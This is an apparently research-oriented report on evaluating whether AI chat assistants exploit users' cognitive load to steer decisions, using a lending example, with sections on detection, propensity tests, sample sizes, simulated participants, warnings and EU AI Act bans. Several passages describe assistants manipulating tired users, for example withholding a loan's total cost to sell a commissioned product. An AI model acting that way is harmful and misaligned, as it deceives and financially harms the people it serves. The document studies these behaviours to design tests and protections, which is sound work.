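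Questionnaires could have provided some of the missing information. Sabour and colleagues asked participants about personality, self-esteem, social support and attitudes to AI. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* answered questions about their morals, life goals, income and use of AI, and afterwards rated how manipulative the chatbot had been. Neither team asked how mentally demanding the conversation was or how tired people felt. A short rating of mental demand would at least have shown whether the people who found the chat hardest also shifted most, although the chat itself might have caused both the difficulty and the shift.

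The experiment by Sabour and colleagues came closest to having a model estimate someone's state. Before each reply, the manipulative assistants had to reason about the person's beliefs, wishes, intentions and emotions, and consider weaknesses linked to their personality. An assistant following those instructions could have noticed that someone was losing track and exploited it. But the researchers did not ask the assistants to estimate cognitive load, and they did not measure it themselves, so they could not have checked an estimate.

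Without that information, the average results fit very different effects of load. The persuading chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page. If 30% of the shoppers were under cognitive load, the rise could have been 60 points among them and about 30 among everyone else. It could also have been 10 points among shoppers under load, because they lost interest or missed the pitch, and about 51 among the rest.

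## Designing an evaluation of load exploitation

An experiment that randomly imposed load on some of the shoppers could distinguish between these possibilities. But a null result from one big trial of a chatbot that exploits load would be hard to interpret, because the system might have failed to detect who was under load, or detected it and then picked the wrong strategy. Testing each step separately makes more sense.

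| Test | What researchers vary | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a person is under load | How accurate the load estimates are |
| Strategy | Load and persuasive strategy | Which strategy works in which state |
| Exploitation | Whether the estimate belongs to the user | Whether fitting the strategy to load changes choices |
| Propensity | Signs of load in the conversation | Whether a model does this without instructions |

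### Testing the load estimate

In the detection test, people chat with the assistant both with and without imposed load, in random order, and researchers check the system's estimates against the condition. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, provide a useful template. They had 162 people do three versions of a task, such as questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. In one version of the mystery, the chatbot inserted advertisements and kept changing the file numbers that people needed. In another, it restated every request, summarised every file and repeatedly invited the next question. Average workload on NASA-TLX rose from 277 out of 600 in the plain version to 345 and 314. (Kuo and colleagues class the advertisements as intrinsic load, though by the usual definition they are extraneous.)

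This template has a drawback for testing detectors, because the chatbot's own text differs between versions. A detector could learn to recognise a long-winded chatbot rather than a user under load. Researchers should therefore also impose load from outside the conversation, for example by asking users to remember digits, and keep the chatbot's text the same. They should include decoys too, such as rested people typing on a phone or in a hurry, to check whether the detector is flagging short messages rather than load.

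The test has to use people and tasks that were not in the detector's training data. If the detector is trained on some of a person's messages and tested on others, it may recognise her rather than detect her cognitive load. A detector trained on conversations about loans should also be tested on a different topic, such as phone contracts.

Researchers should report the detector's sensitivity, specificity and calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the users it rates as 60% likely to be under load actually are. A detector that is well calibrated in the laboratory can be poorly calibrated outside it if a smaller share of people are under load there. It would also help to compare the detector with a crude rule that a seller could use for free, such as flagging everyone after 11 p.m.

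### Crossing load with strategy

The strategy test randomly assigns each person to be loaded or unloaded and to hear either detailed evidence or simple cues, which gives four groups. In the lending example, cues persuade 8 percentage points more of the loaded users than evidence does, but 10 points fewer of the unloaded users.

The difference between those two effects, 18 points, is the interaction between load and strategy. The main effect of strategy is its average effect across the two states, which is a loss of 1 point if half the participants are loaded. An experimenter who looked only at that average would think the strategies were about equally good and miss that the better one depends on load, which is the reason for detecting it.

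The experiment also needs a neutral assistant that gives both loans' costs and recommends neither. People under load are worse at arithmetic, so some would choose loan B even if nobody tried to persuade them. Without the neutral assistant, researchers might blame persuasion for mistakes that load alone caused.

### The shuffled estimate

The exploitation test compares three arms. The first uses the best fixed policy for everyone. The second runs an adaptive policy on each user's own load estimate, and the third runs the same adaptive policy on another user's estimate.

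The shuffled arm is necessary because an adaptive policy, unlike a fixed one, both uses a mixture of strategies and decides which users get which. In the lending example, the detector flags 35% of users, who then hear cues. With shuffled estimates, 35% still hear cues, but they are no more likely than anyone else to be loaded. The instructions, the software and the number of users who get each strategy all stay the same, so any difference in results must come from matching estimates to the right people.

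With their own estimates, 26.68% of users accept the loan. With shuffled ones, 24.79% do, so the match is worth 1.89 points. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, give the general formula for this quantity, which an earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019), also uses:

value of matching = Y(rule) − [p × Y(cues for all) + (1 − p) × Y(evidence for all)]

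Y is the share of users who accept under each policy, and p is the share to whom the rule gives cues. Li and Imai show that this value equals the covariance between whether the rule gives a person cues and how much cues increase that person's chance of accepting. The value is positive if the rule tends to give cues to people on whom they work better.

An adaptive policy can beat the shuffled arm and still not be worth using. If only 10% of the lender's users were under load, the detector would beat the shuffled arm by 0.8 points but do 1.2 points worse than giving everyone evidence. Li and Imai illustrate the same problem with a rule that picks people well but gets worse results than a cruder rule.

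Research on political messages shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used a simulation to estimate the effect of fitting messages to personality. Removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, while going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. Comparisons with generic messages have shown weaker results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no statistically significant advantage for GPT-4's targeted messages over its untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts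 agreed with their critics that testing one model with one way of prompting it cannot rule out gains from personalisation. Similarly, the failure of one load policy would not rule out gains from exploiting load.

To isolate the effect of load, researchers should swap whole sequences of load estimates between conversations, because shuffling individual estimates would make them fluctuate more than real ones. Separate software should choose the strategy, because a model that can read the conversation might detect the user's load anyway and ignore the false estimate. Estimates may also reflect lasting traits, such as poor spelling, so researchers could swap them between sessions with the same person. Those traits stay much the same, so if correctly timed estimates still work better, the cause must be something that changed between sessions. Randomly imposing load can test whether that cause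 is load.

### Whether a model does it unprompted

The propensity test gives a model a persuasive goal and no instructions about load, much like the condition in which Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini only a hidden goal. Each conversation needs two versions with the same loans, facts and questions. In one, the borrower writes normally, and in the other she repeats a question, loses track of a figure and says she is exhausted. Messages from people in the detection test would be better than invented ones, which might exaggerate the signs of load.

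Researchers can then compare the replies, noting, for example, whether the model states both total costs, whether it suggests waiting until tomorrow, and how hard it pushes her to apply. Missing totals are easier to identify than manipulative phrases such as guilt trips. Akbulut and colleagues checked their automated judge of manipulative phrases against human annotations, including 5,401 from crowd workers, but only for public policy, so a judge for loan conversations would need its own check.

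A model with nothing to sell may also write shorter replies to a tired user. The test therefore needs the same twins without the sales goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model states loan B's total cost this often:

| | Normal messages | Signs of load |
|---|---|---|
| No sales goal | 95% | 90% |
| Sales goal | 70% | 40% |

Signs of cognitive load reduce disclosure by 5 points when the model has no sales goal and by 30 points when it has one. The 25-point difference measures how much the sales goal adds to the effect of load. About 75 independent replies per cell would be enough to detect a difference this large. Repeated replies to the same borrower would not be independent, so researchers would need dozens of scenarios with different products and people.

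This evaluation also needs the decoys from the detection test. If the model also leaves out the total cost for a cheerful, terse customer on a phone, it is reacting to short messages rather than to cognitive load. That could still harm users under load, but the fix would be different.

### Outcomes beyond agreement

A signed application shows that the assistant persuaded the borrower, but not that it harmed her. To find out whether she chose badly by her own standard, researchers can ask her before the conversation, when she isn't under cognitive load, what she wants most from a loan. If she says the lowest total cost and later picks loan B, she has chosen against her own aim. She may have had a good reason to change her mind, such as realising that she can't afford the higher payment, so it helps to ask her the same question again the next day.

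Regret is also a useful outcome to measure, as long as people know what happened. Researchers can explain how the assistant chose its message, show the borrower what it left out, and let her change her choice for free. Whether she switches is better evidence of regret than what she says she feels. Some people will also switch after talking to a neutral assistant, so researchers should subtract that group's switching rate from the rate for the persuasive assistant.

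To measure persistence, researchers contact people again after the load has gone. After each of four weekly conversations, Carrillo and colleagues measured people's conviction, how much they thought their opinion had changed, and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. It is sensible to keep these measures separate because a person can feel influenced without acting on it. But only 814 of the initial 2,545 participants completed all four weeks. In a study of load, the people who drop out may be the busiest, so the follow-up should be short and well paid.

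To measure whether users noticed the influence, researchers should also ask which loan the assistant favoured, because asking whether it was biased invites guesses. They should put the same question to people who had a neutral assistant. A user under cognitive load who can't answer may have missed the steering at the time, or noticed it and forgotten.

Each added outcome raises the chance of a false alarm, and guarding against that takes more people. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives an example from an experiment on racial discrimination in access to justice. A sample of 720 was enough to detect two main effects and an interaction when the error rate was controlled separately for each test. Controlling it across all the tests raised the sample to 1,056. An evaluation of load exploitation could avoid some of this increase by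 naming one main outcome in advance, preferably choices that go against the user's own standard.

### Exploitation or helpful simplification

What people choose when they are rested and fully informed is a better benchmark than message length, since both a helpful assistant and an exploitative one might write less to a tired user. Suppose 20% of rested people choose loan B, compared with 30% of people under cognitive load who get the same information. A short reply that lowers the 30% to 22% has helped people under load choose more as they would when rested, while one that raises it to 45% has moved their choices further from the benchmark.

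Researchers should also ask borrowers which loan costs more in total, since a borrower told only to "take loan A" could make the right choice without knowing the answer.

Another test is to switch the commission from loan B to loan A. A model that simplifies honestly should keep the most important facts whichever loan pays the company. If the model tells users under load only about monthly payments when it is selling loan B, and only about totals when it is selling loan A, it is simplifying for the seller's benefit. Comparing these replies with those to users not under load would show whether load makes the slant worse.

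### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is real. To compare two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, they need roughly this many people per arm:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared, because 80% power requires a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error. Perfect detection would raise acceptance from 26.4% to 28.8% in the lending example, which gives

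n = 7.84 × (0.194 + 0.205) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 5,400

The imperfect detector raises it only to 26.68%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so an improvement about a ninth as large requires about 72 times as many people.

| Comparison | Acceptance rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and perfect detector | 26.4% and 28.8% | 5,400 |
| Fixed policy and imperfect detector | 26.4% and 26.68% | 390,000 |
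| Shuffled and true estimates, imperfect detector | 24.79% and 26.68% | 8,400 |
| Fixed policy and imperfect detector, loaded users only | 18% and 23.6% | 820 |

The last row matters most to anyone worried about harm. An evaluator who imposed load on every participant could detect the effect on loaded people with a sample of 1,640. The trial of all users would need 780,000 participants, and its result would mainly interest the seller.

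The strategy test has its own difficulty, because interactions are usually hard to measure. Suppose N people divide equally among the four groups, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect compares two halves of the sample:

standard error of main effect = √[σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)] = 2σ ÷ √N

The interaction compares two differences, each between groups of N/4 people:

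standard error of interaction = √[4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)] = 4σ ÷ √N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Halving it takes four times as many people, so if the main effect needs a sample of N, an interaction of the same size needs 4N. If the interaction is half as large, its standard error has to halve again, which takes 16N. An experiment that needs 200 people for the main effect would therefore need 800 for an interaction of the same size and 3,200 for one half that size.

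This rule comes from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. According to the post, a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and when it gets a significant result for the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. This is a good reason to distrust small studies in which load appears to greatly change a message's effect.

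In medicine, researchers often use a factorial design to test two treatments in one trial. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes a description from 2000 that says such trials are commonly planned on the assumption that the treatments don't interact. That would be a bad assumption for a study of load, because the interaction is what the study is meant to measure.

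*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a later post on the same blog, explains that the factor of 16 isn't universal. If a sales pitch gains 15 points among unloaded people and 25 among loaded ones, the interaction is 10 points, half the main effect of 20, so the rule applies. In the lending example, the better strategy changes with load, so the interaction is 18 points and the main effect is only 1. Detecting that interaction takes about 690 people in total, compared with about 56,000 for the main effect. A modest experiment could therefore detect a strong reversal but would probably miss a pitch that works only somewhat better on loaded people.

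### Combining the separate results

If researchers know how accurate the detector is and how well each strategy works in each state, they can calculate the adaptive policy's gain over evidence for everyone:

gain = (share loaded × sensitivity × gain per loaded user) − (share unloaded × false-alarm rate × loss per unloaded user)

= 0.3 × 0.7 × 8 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.28 points

The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The strategy test would need about 420 people in each of its four groups to detect the 8-point gain among loaded users. About 1,600 more sessions, 900 with load and 700 without, would measure sensitivity and specificity to within about 3 points. An evaluator could run a study of this size, and could redo the calculation for a better detector or a different share of loaded users without running another trial.

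With these samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −1.2 to 1.7 points. The lender couldn't conclude from this whether the detector is worth using, but a gain of 3 or 4 points would be very unlikely. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the effects of the two strategies, so adding participants to the strategy test would narrow the interval much more than further work on measuring the detector.

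Combining the results depends on several assumptions:

- Load from remembering digits has to change people's responses in the same way as load from comparing loans or looking after a child.
- The loaded users whom the detector catches have to respond like those it misses. If it catches only the most overloaded, they may be easier to sway, or they may have stopped reading.
- The strategy must not change the load estimate. Six long messages full of evidence could overload someone who was coping well before.
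- The share of loaded users has to come from actual customers, since an experimenter chooses that share in the laboratory.

Li and Imai's method removes the assumption about caught and missed users. Researchers record a load estimate for each participant before randomly assigning them a strategy. They can then estimate how an adaptive policy would have performed by looking at the participants who were assigned the strategy it would have chosen. This requires random assignment, participants who don't influence one another, and a sample that represents the users of interest. Li and Imai show that, for some measures, reusing such a trial gives more precise estimates than running a new trial of the adaptive policy.

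It saves people in the lending example because unflagged users get evidence under both policies, so only flagged users contribute to the difference between them. Finding the necessary 44,000 flagged users per strategy would mean screening about 250,000 people instead of enrolling 780,000. That is still too many for most evaluators, so a more realistic final check would be to run the 1,640-person trial on loaded users with the complete system. If its result differed much from what the separate tests predicted, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

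### Simulated participants

Simulating participants with language models would make the evaluation cheaper. Kuo and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could predict people's NASA-TLX scores by doing the same tasks and rating the workload. Its predictions were best when it played a human and carried out the task instead of only reading about it. In that setup, the correlation between its scores and people's reached 0.834 on the mystery task.

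That number makes the simulation look more accurate than it is. It pools 54 pairs of averages, one for each of the questionnaire's six ratings in each of nine scenarios. A model could do quite well just by rating chatting as more mentally than physically demanding. The simulated scores were also far off. People rated the plain mystery task at 277 out of 600, while simulated people rated it at 102. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by rescaling the simulated scores to fit the human ratings, but they measured the improvement on the same data.

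Simulated participants also misjudged what made tasks hard. People found the badly laid-out shopping website more demanding than the one with a more complicated task (201 versus 158), but simulated participants ranked them the other way round. They also reversed the human ranking for emails, though the human difference there was small enough to be due to chance.

The simulated participants were also too alike. In the plain email task, their total scores varied about a fourteenth as much as real people's did. Anyone who used that spread to plan a comparison between two groups would need nearly 200 times as many people as they recruited. Together, this and GPT-4.1's failure to reproduce the effects of load on choices are a strong reason not to use simulated participants to determine whether a system exploits load. Kuo and colleagues don't recommend replacing people either. They suggest using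 simulations to compare a task with a modified version of itself, which could help researchers choose a way of imposing load before they pay anyone to try it.

#### Simulated people with known rules

Another approach is to specify exactly how a simulated person changes her mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave language models mathematical rules for updating their beliefs. In a persuasion game, one player chooses what evidence to show and another decides what to do. In this study, a prosecutor presented evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey to a language model playing the court. Large models could follow the rules when given them in a prompt, but small ones needed training.

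One of these rules, Grether's α–β model, could represent a simple theory of load. For two possibilities, it says

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

With α and β both at 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a borrower thinks there is a 50% chance that loan B suits her, then reads a cost comparison that should count four to one against it. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. If load lowers β to 0.5, her odds fall only to 1:2, or 33%. Lowering β captures weaker responses to good arguments, but simple cues would need a separate β that falls less or even rises.

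Cheng and colleagues did not test load, and a model that follows this equation is not evidence that people follow it. The model is most useful for testing the evaluation. Researchers could simulate thousands of borrowers with a known effect of load, run the planned analysis, and check whether it recovers that effect. They could also simulate borrowers with no effect of load and count how often the analysis reports one.

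These simulations could also help a manipulator. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker, and these models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian decision-makers. The advantage held when the target was GPT-5-mini. A seller could train a model the same way on simulated users under cognitive load, so evaluators should think carefully before releasing realistic simulations.

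### Consent, debriefing and stakes

Telling participants that a chatbot will try to exploit their load would ruin the experiment, but they can still give meaningful consent. Researchers can tell them at the start that some assistants in the study may try to influence them, that some tasks are demanding, and that the software records their typing, then reveal which assistant does what at the end. The warning may make participants more suspicious than ordinary customers, which would reduce the measured effect, but this is an acceptable tradeoff. Recording keystrokes needs separate permission because the log could include things people typed and then deleted.

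The stakes should be large enough for participants to care about but too small to hurt them. Akbulut and colleagues did this with invented products and small bonuses, under the supervision of an internal ethics board chaired by independent academics. Researchers studying load could invent two loans and offer participants an extra dollar, on top of fair pay, for choosing the better one, then pay everyone the dollar afterwards. Because the products don't exist, no participant would leave with a false belief about a real lender. The small stakes also limit the findings, since a person with a dollar at stake may be more careless than one signing for a $5,000 loan.

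Researchers should impose load for a few minutes and let people stop without losing their pay. Keeping people awake all night, or recruiting people in debt for a study of loans, would be more realistic but much harder to justify. The results will therefore probably provide little evidence about those who are most exhausted or most desperate for money.

Akbulut and colleagues ended with a video, written explanations and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood what had happened. The timing of this step matters more when participants have been under load, because someone who has just spent twenty minutes juggling figures may click through the explanation carelessly, as she did with the loan. The debriefing should come after a break, state plainly which claims were misleading, and let her withdraw her data. A short message the next day could repeat the main points and ask whether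 she still wants her data in the study.

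## Protecting loaded users through design, warnings and law

The load estimate that would let a lender exploit the borrower could also help her. If the assistant detects at half past midnight that she has lost track, it could shorten its answer, suggest a break, or save the comparison for the morning. A company that gives up load detection loses these uses, but if it keeps the software, it has to be trusted not to exploit borrowers with it.

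### Helping with the same estimate

Protection can tolerate a worse detector than persuasion can. In the lending example, switching to simple cues paid only if more than 55.6% of flagged users were loaded, because cues lost sales among rested people. Suppose the assistant instead offers flagged users the chance to save the conversation and finish tomorrow. On an invented scale, the offer is worth 10 points to a loaded user and costs a rested one 2 points of annoyance. The same break-even formula gives

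2 ÷ (2 + 10) = 16.7%

The detector in that example clears this threshold even when only 10% of users are loaded, because 28% of the people it flags would actually be loaded. At that rate it would lose the lender sales, but it would be good enough for deciding whom to offer a break. Its mistakes would still fall mostly on slow typists, and an older customer might dislike being told repeatedly to rest.

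Some protections don't require detecting a user's cognitive load. For example, an assistant can state both totals in one line for everyone, because this barely inconveniences rested users. An estimate of load is mainly useful for deciding when to use protections that would irritate someone who is coping well.

The chatbot in *Prism* is meant to lower load for every user. People often begin with a vague request, and the chatbot has to ask what they want. Its developers built a dataset of 429 common requests that records which details depend on others, as the activities for a trip depend on the destination. The chatbot puts independent questions together in one table and saves the dependent ones for later. On one set of complex requests, 11.5% of its questions came before the details they depended on, compared with 30% to 51.5% for three other methods built on the same Llama model. A loan assistant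 that worked this way would find out how much the borrower can pay each month before asking how long a loan she wants.

In the 20-person test, each participant did complex tasks with *Prism* and the three other systems. They took 34.8% less time with *Prism* than with one rival and 22.3% less than with another, and rated it 8.35 out of 10 on average. The brain recordings are less convincing. The paper describes people using *Prism* first and then the other systems, with total brain activity rising from one system to the next. If everyone used them in that order, growing tiredness could explain the rise, and it might have affected the times and ratings too.

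### Controlling what the estimate can change

The simplest control is to keep behavioural data away from the model. If the application never passes on keystrokes or reply delays, the model has only the text, and an inspector can confirm this by checking the model's inputs. But users may still reveal their load in the text, for example by writing "I'm exhausted", and the application could still act on the timing itself. A stricter rule would stop the application from recording keystroke timing. Users would lose little, because the evidence that typing reveals load is weak.

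A company could also allow software to estimate a user's cognitive load but limit what the estimate affects. One part of the software would choose which loan to recommend and which facts every answer must contain, without access to the estimate. Another part would use the estimate to decide how to lay out those facts and whether to suggest a break. Without the fixed list of facts, an instruction to simplify would allow the software to say only "Loan B saves you $45 a month". Even with the list, a language model that reads the whole conversation can make its own inferences about the user, which rules about the official estimate don't control.

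Audits can catch this because they examine the replies. An auditor can replay a conversation with the estimate changed from loaded to rested. If the software produces no explicit estimate, the auditor can use paired conversations like those in the propensity test. Audits require access to the company's system, will miss small effects, and may come after customers have signed. They work best alongside limits on use, because the auditor can then check replies against the list of required facts.

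### Warning people

Those controls depend on the company that runs the assistant. If someone else can show people a warning, it might protect them even when the company wants to exploit them.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment, and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The models argued against each participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was close to neutral.

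People who saw the warning changed their views 48.1% less than people who didn't (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. General trust in AI hardly changed, so the warning doesn't seem to have put people off chatbots altogether. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

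The warning and labels in the e-book experiments cut the persuading chatbot's advantage by only about 15%, and may not have cut it at all. Warnings may therefore work better for political arguments than for shopping.

Orchinik and Rand tested their warning without imposing load. Whether it would still help loaded users depends on how it works. If it prompts people to look for gaps in an argument, load should weaken it, much as the comic film seems to have kept fraternity members from arguing back. If it makes people discount whatever the chatbot tells them, it needs little working memory and might still help. But a tired borrower who discounts everything would also ignore an honest assistant telling her that loan A is cheaper.

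Where a warning appears probably matters. A borrower doesn't have to remember "We earn a commission on loan B" from the start of the conversation if it appears beside the button that submits her application.

### Training people in advance

People can train while they are rested. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about fifteen minutes playing the part of a language model. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers, and chose which of two replies human raters would score higher. Some exercises showed how models use emotional appeals and personalisation to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

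Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands. Training lowered the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%. If a chatbot persuaded half of the untrained people, it would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. The confidence interval for this reduction in odds runs from 1% to 66%, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

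The charity's chatbot also did worse with trained people. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training may build general resistance instead of teaching people to recognise manipulation. They also found that neither people's self-rated knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the effect, so it isn't clear what the training changed.

Participants met the chatbot soon after the training, and nobody tested whether the effect would still hold weeks later, when they were tired. In the hotel task, trained people also spent about a third longer with the chatbot. If the extra time protected them, someone in a hurry would lose the benefit. Enough practice can make a skill nearly automatic, but fifteen minutes of training is unlikely to be enough.

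### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a computer's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such steps by showing people photographs of meals and asking them which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer by themselves first, or wait thirty seconds.

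The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, they followed it 64% of the time if the advice came at once and 48% of the time with a forcing step. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% with a forcing step, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so they may do less for anyone too tired to think hard.

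Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on a longer task, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. Before giving feedback, people identified the plan's hidden assumptions, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both exercises, or did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes. But neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise, so the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

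An adjusted analysis in the same paper gives people who looked for assumptions lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. It also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on faulty drafts, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Average workload ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups, which is mildly encouraging, but the experiment didn't include people who were already under load.

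Studies of time pressure give some idea of how cognitive load might affect users, although the two aren't the same. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry relied too much on AI advice that came before they had answered for themselves. People with plenty of time didn't show this pattern. This suggests letting rushed users answer before they see the advice. However, *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a finding that early access to a language model supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. Delaying help may therefore hurt rushed users, who need it most.

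*Who Thinks First?* presents a system that releases AI features gradually as the user engages with the task. A borrower under heavy cognitive load might never do enough to unlock the comparison she needs.

Most forcing functions require effort that a loaded user can't spare, but a delay until the next day takes no effort at midnight and gives the load time to pass. The lender could let her fill in the application at night but require her to confirm it the next day, with both totals on the screen. None of these trials tested an overnight delay, and it wouldn't help someone much if they are overloaded every day.

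### What the EU AI Act bans

A lender that profits from tired customers has little reason to adopt any of these protections unless the law requires it. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025. The Commission issued guidelines on the bans two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding.

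Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that supply or use an AI system if all of the following hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
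- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Exploiting cognitive load could well count as a manipulative technique. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Being overloaded at midnight is surely one such factor. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. "Loan B saves you $45 a month" could be an example.

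The ban can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The guidelines mention systems that, like the simulated therapist, learn manipulative techniques because these earn users' approval. But they exclude incidental manipulation from the ban, as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions.

Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. This test could fail to protect loaded users if the average borrower is rested. However, the guidelines allow authorities to consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised, as it would be if a sales pitch changed with the estimate of a user's load.

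#### How much harm is enough

The harm threshold would probably be the hardest part to meet. The guidelines count financial loss as harm but set no minimum amount, and they require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. An extra $1,164 over five years might meet that test for a borrower close to default but not for one with a good salary. A system that cost a million tired customers $5 each would probably not be banned, because each loss is so small.

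Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Temporary cognitive load is not on that list. The ban might still apply to a system that targets people in severe debt and waits until they are overloaded, because their vulnerability would be economic, but it wouldn't protect a well-paid lawyer who is overloaded after a long day.

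Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the guidelines recommend interpreting the bans narrowly, which makes an authority less likely to treat tiredness as a disability or a social situation.

Ordinary consumer law may be more useful to the borrower. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities only have to show that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, without proving significant harm. The AI Act leaves that law in force.

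The Act also exempts research on systems before their release, so it would not prevent laboratory experiments on exploiting cognitive load. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as on a lender's customers.

#### Fatigue and emotion recognition

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, citing systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It doesn't mention cognitive load, which isn't clearly an emotion or a physical state. A webcam system that labels the borrower "frustrated" would probably count as emotion recognition, while one that labels her "tired" probably wouldn't, even if both labels trigger the same sales pitch.

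The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so it arguably covers typing rhythm. It probably does not cover what a user writes, even if a model infers load from it, because words are not a biometric measurement.

The Act bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. EUobserver notes that the ban is confusing even for emotions, because different passages refer to identifying, inferring and detecting them.

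Recital 44 of the EU AI Act bases its concern about emotion recognition partly on the technology's limited reliability and its failure to generalise across people and situations. Load detectors have the same weaknesses. The Act excludes fatigue from its definition of emotion recognition, which makes sense for a system that keeps a driver awake but is harder to defend for one that helps a lender choose when to offer a customer a loan.

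### What model developers commit to

The Commission's guidelines also place duties on the companies that supply general-purpose models. A supplier should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, rule out banned uses in its contracts, and explain the system's limits. A lender that builds an assistant on the supplier's model must not bypass those safeguards. Both companies could therefore be responsible if the assistant exploits the lender's customers.

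The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the most capable models in more detail. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The manipulation risk mainly covers influence over large populations or over people who make high-stakes decisions. A lender's customers might count as a large population if there were enough of them.

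The leading developers have treated manipulation differently in their safety frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, instead addressing it through usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In its October 2024 policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no specific commitment because the capability was too poorly understood.

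Google DeepMind's framework is built around severe, large-scale harm, so the loan assistant could leave out the total cost whenever a customer seemed tired and still fall far below its threshold. Stopping this would depend on the developer's everyday rules against manipulation, and on someone checking whether the model follows them when the user is tired.
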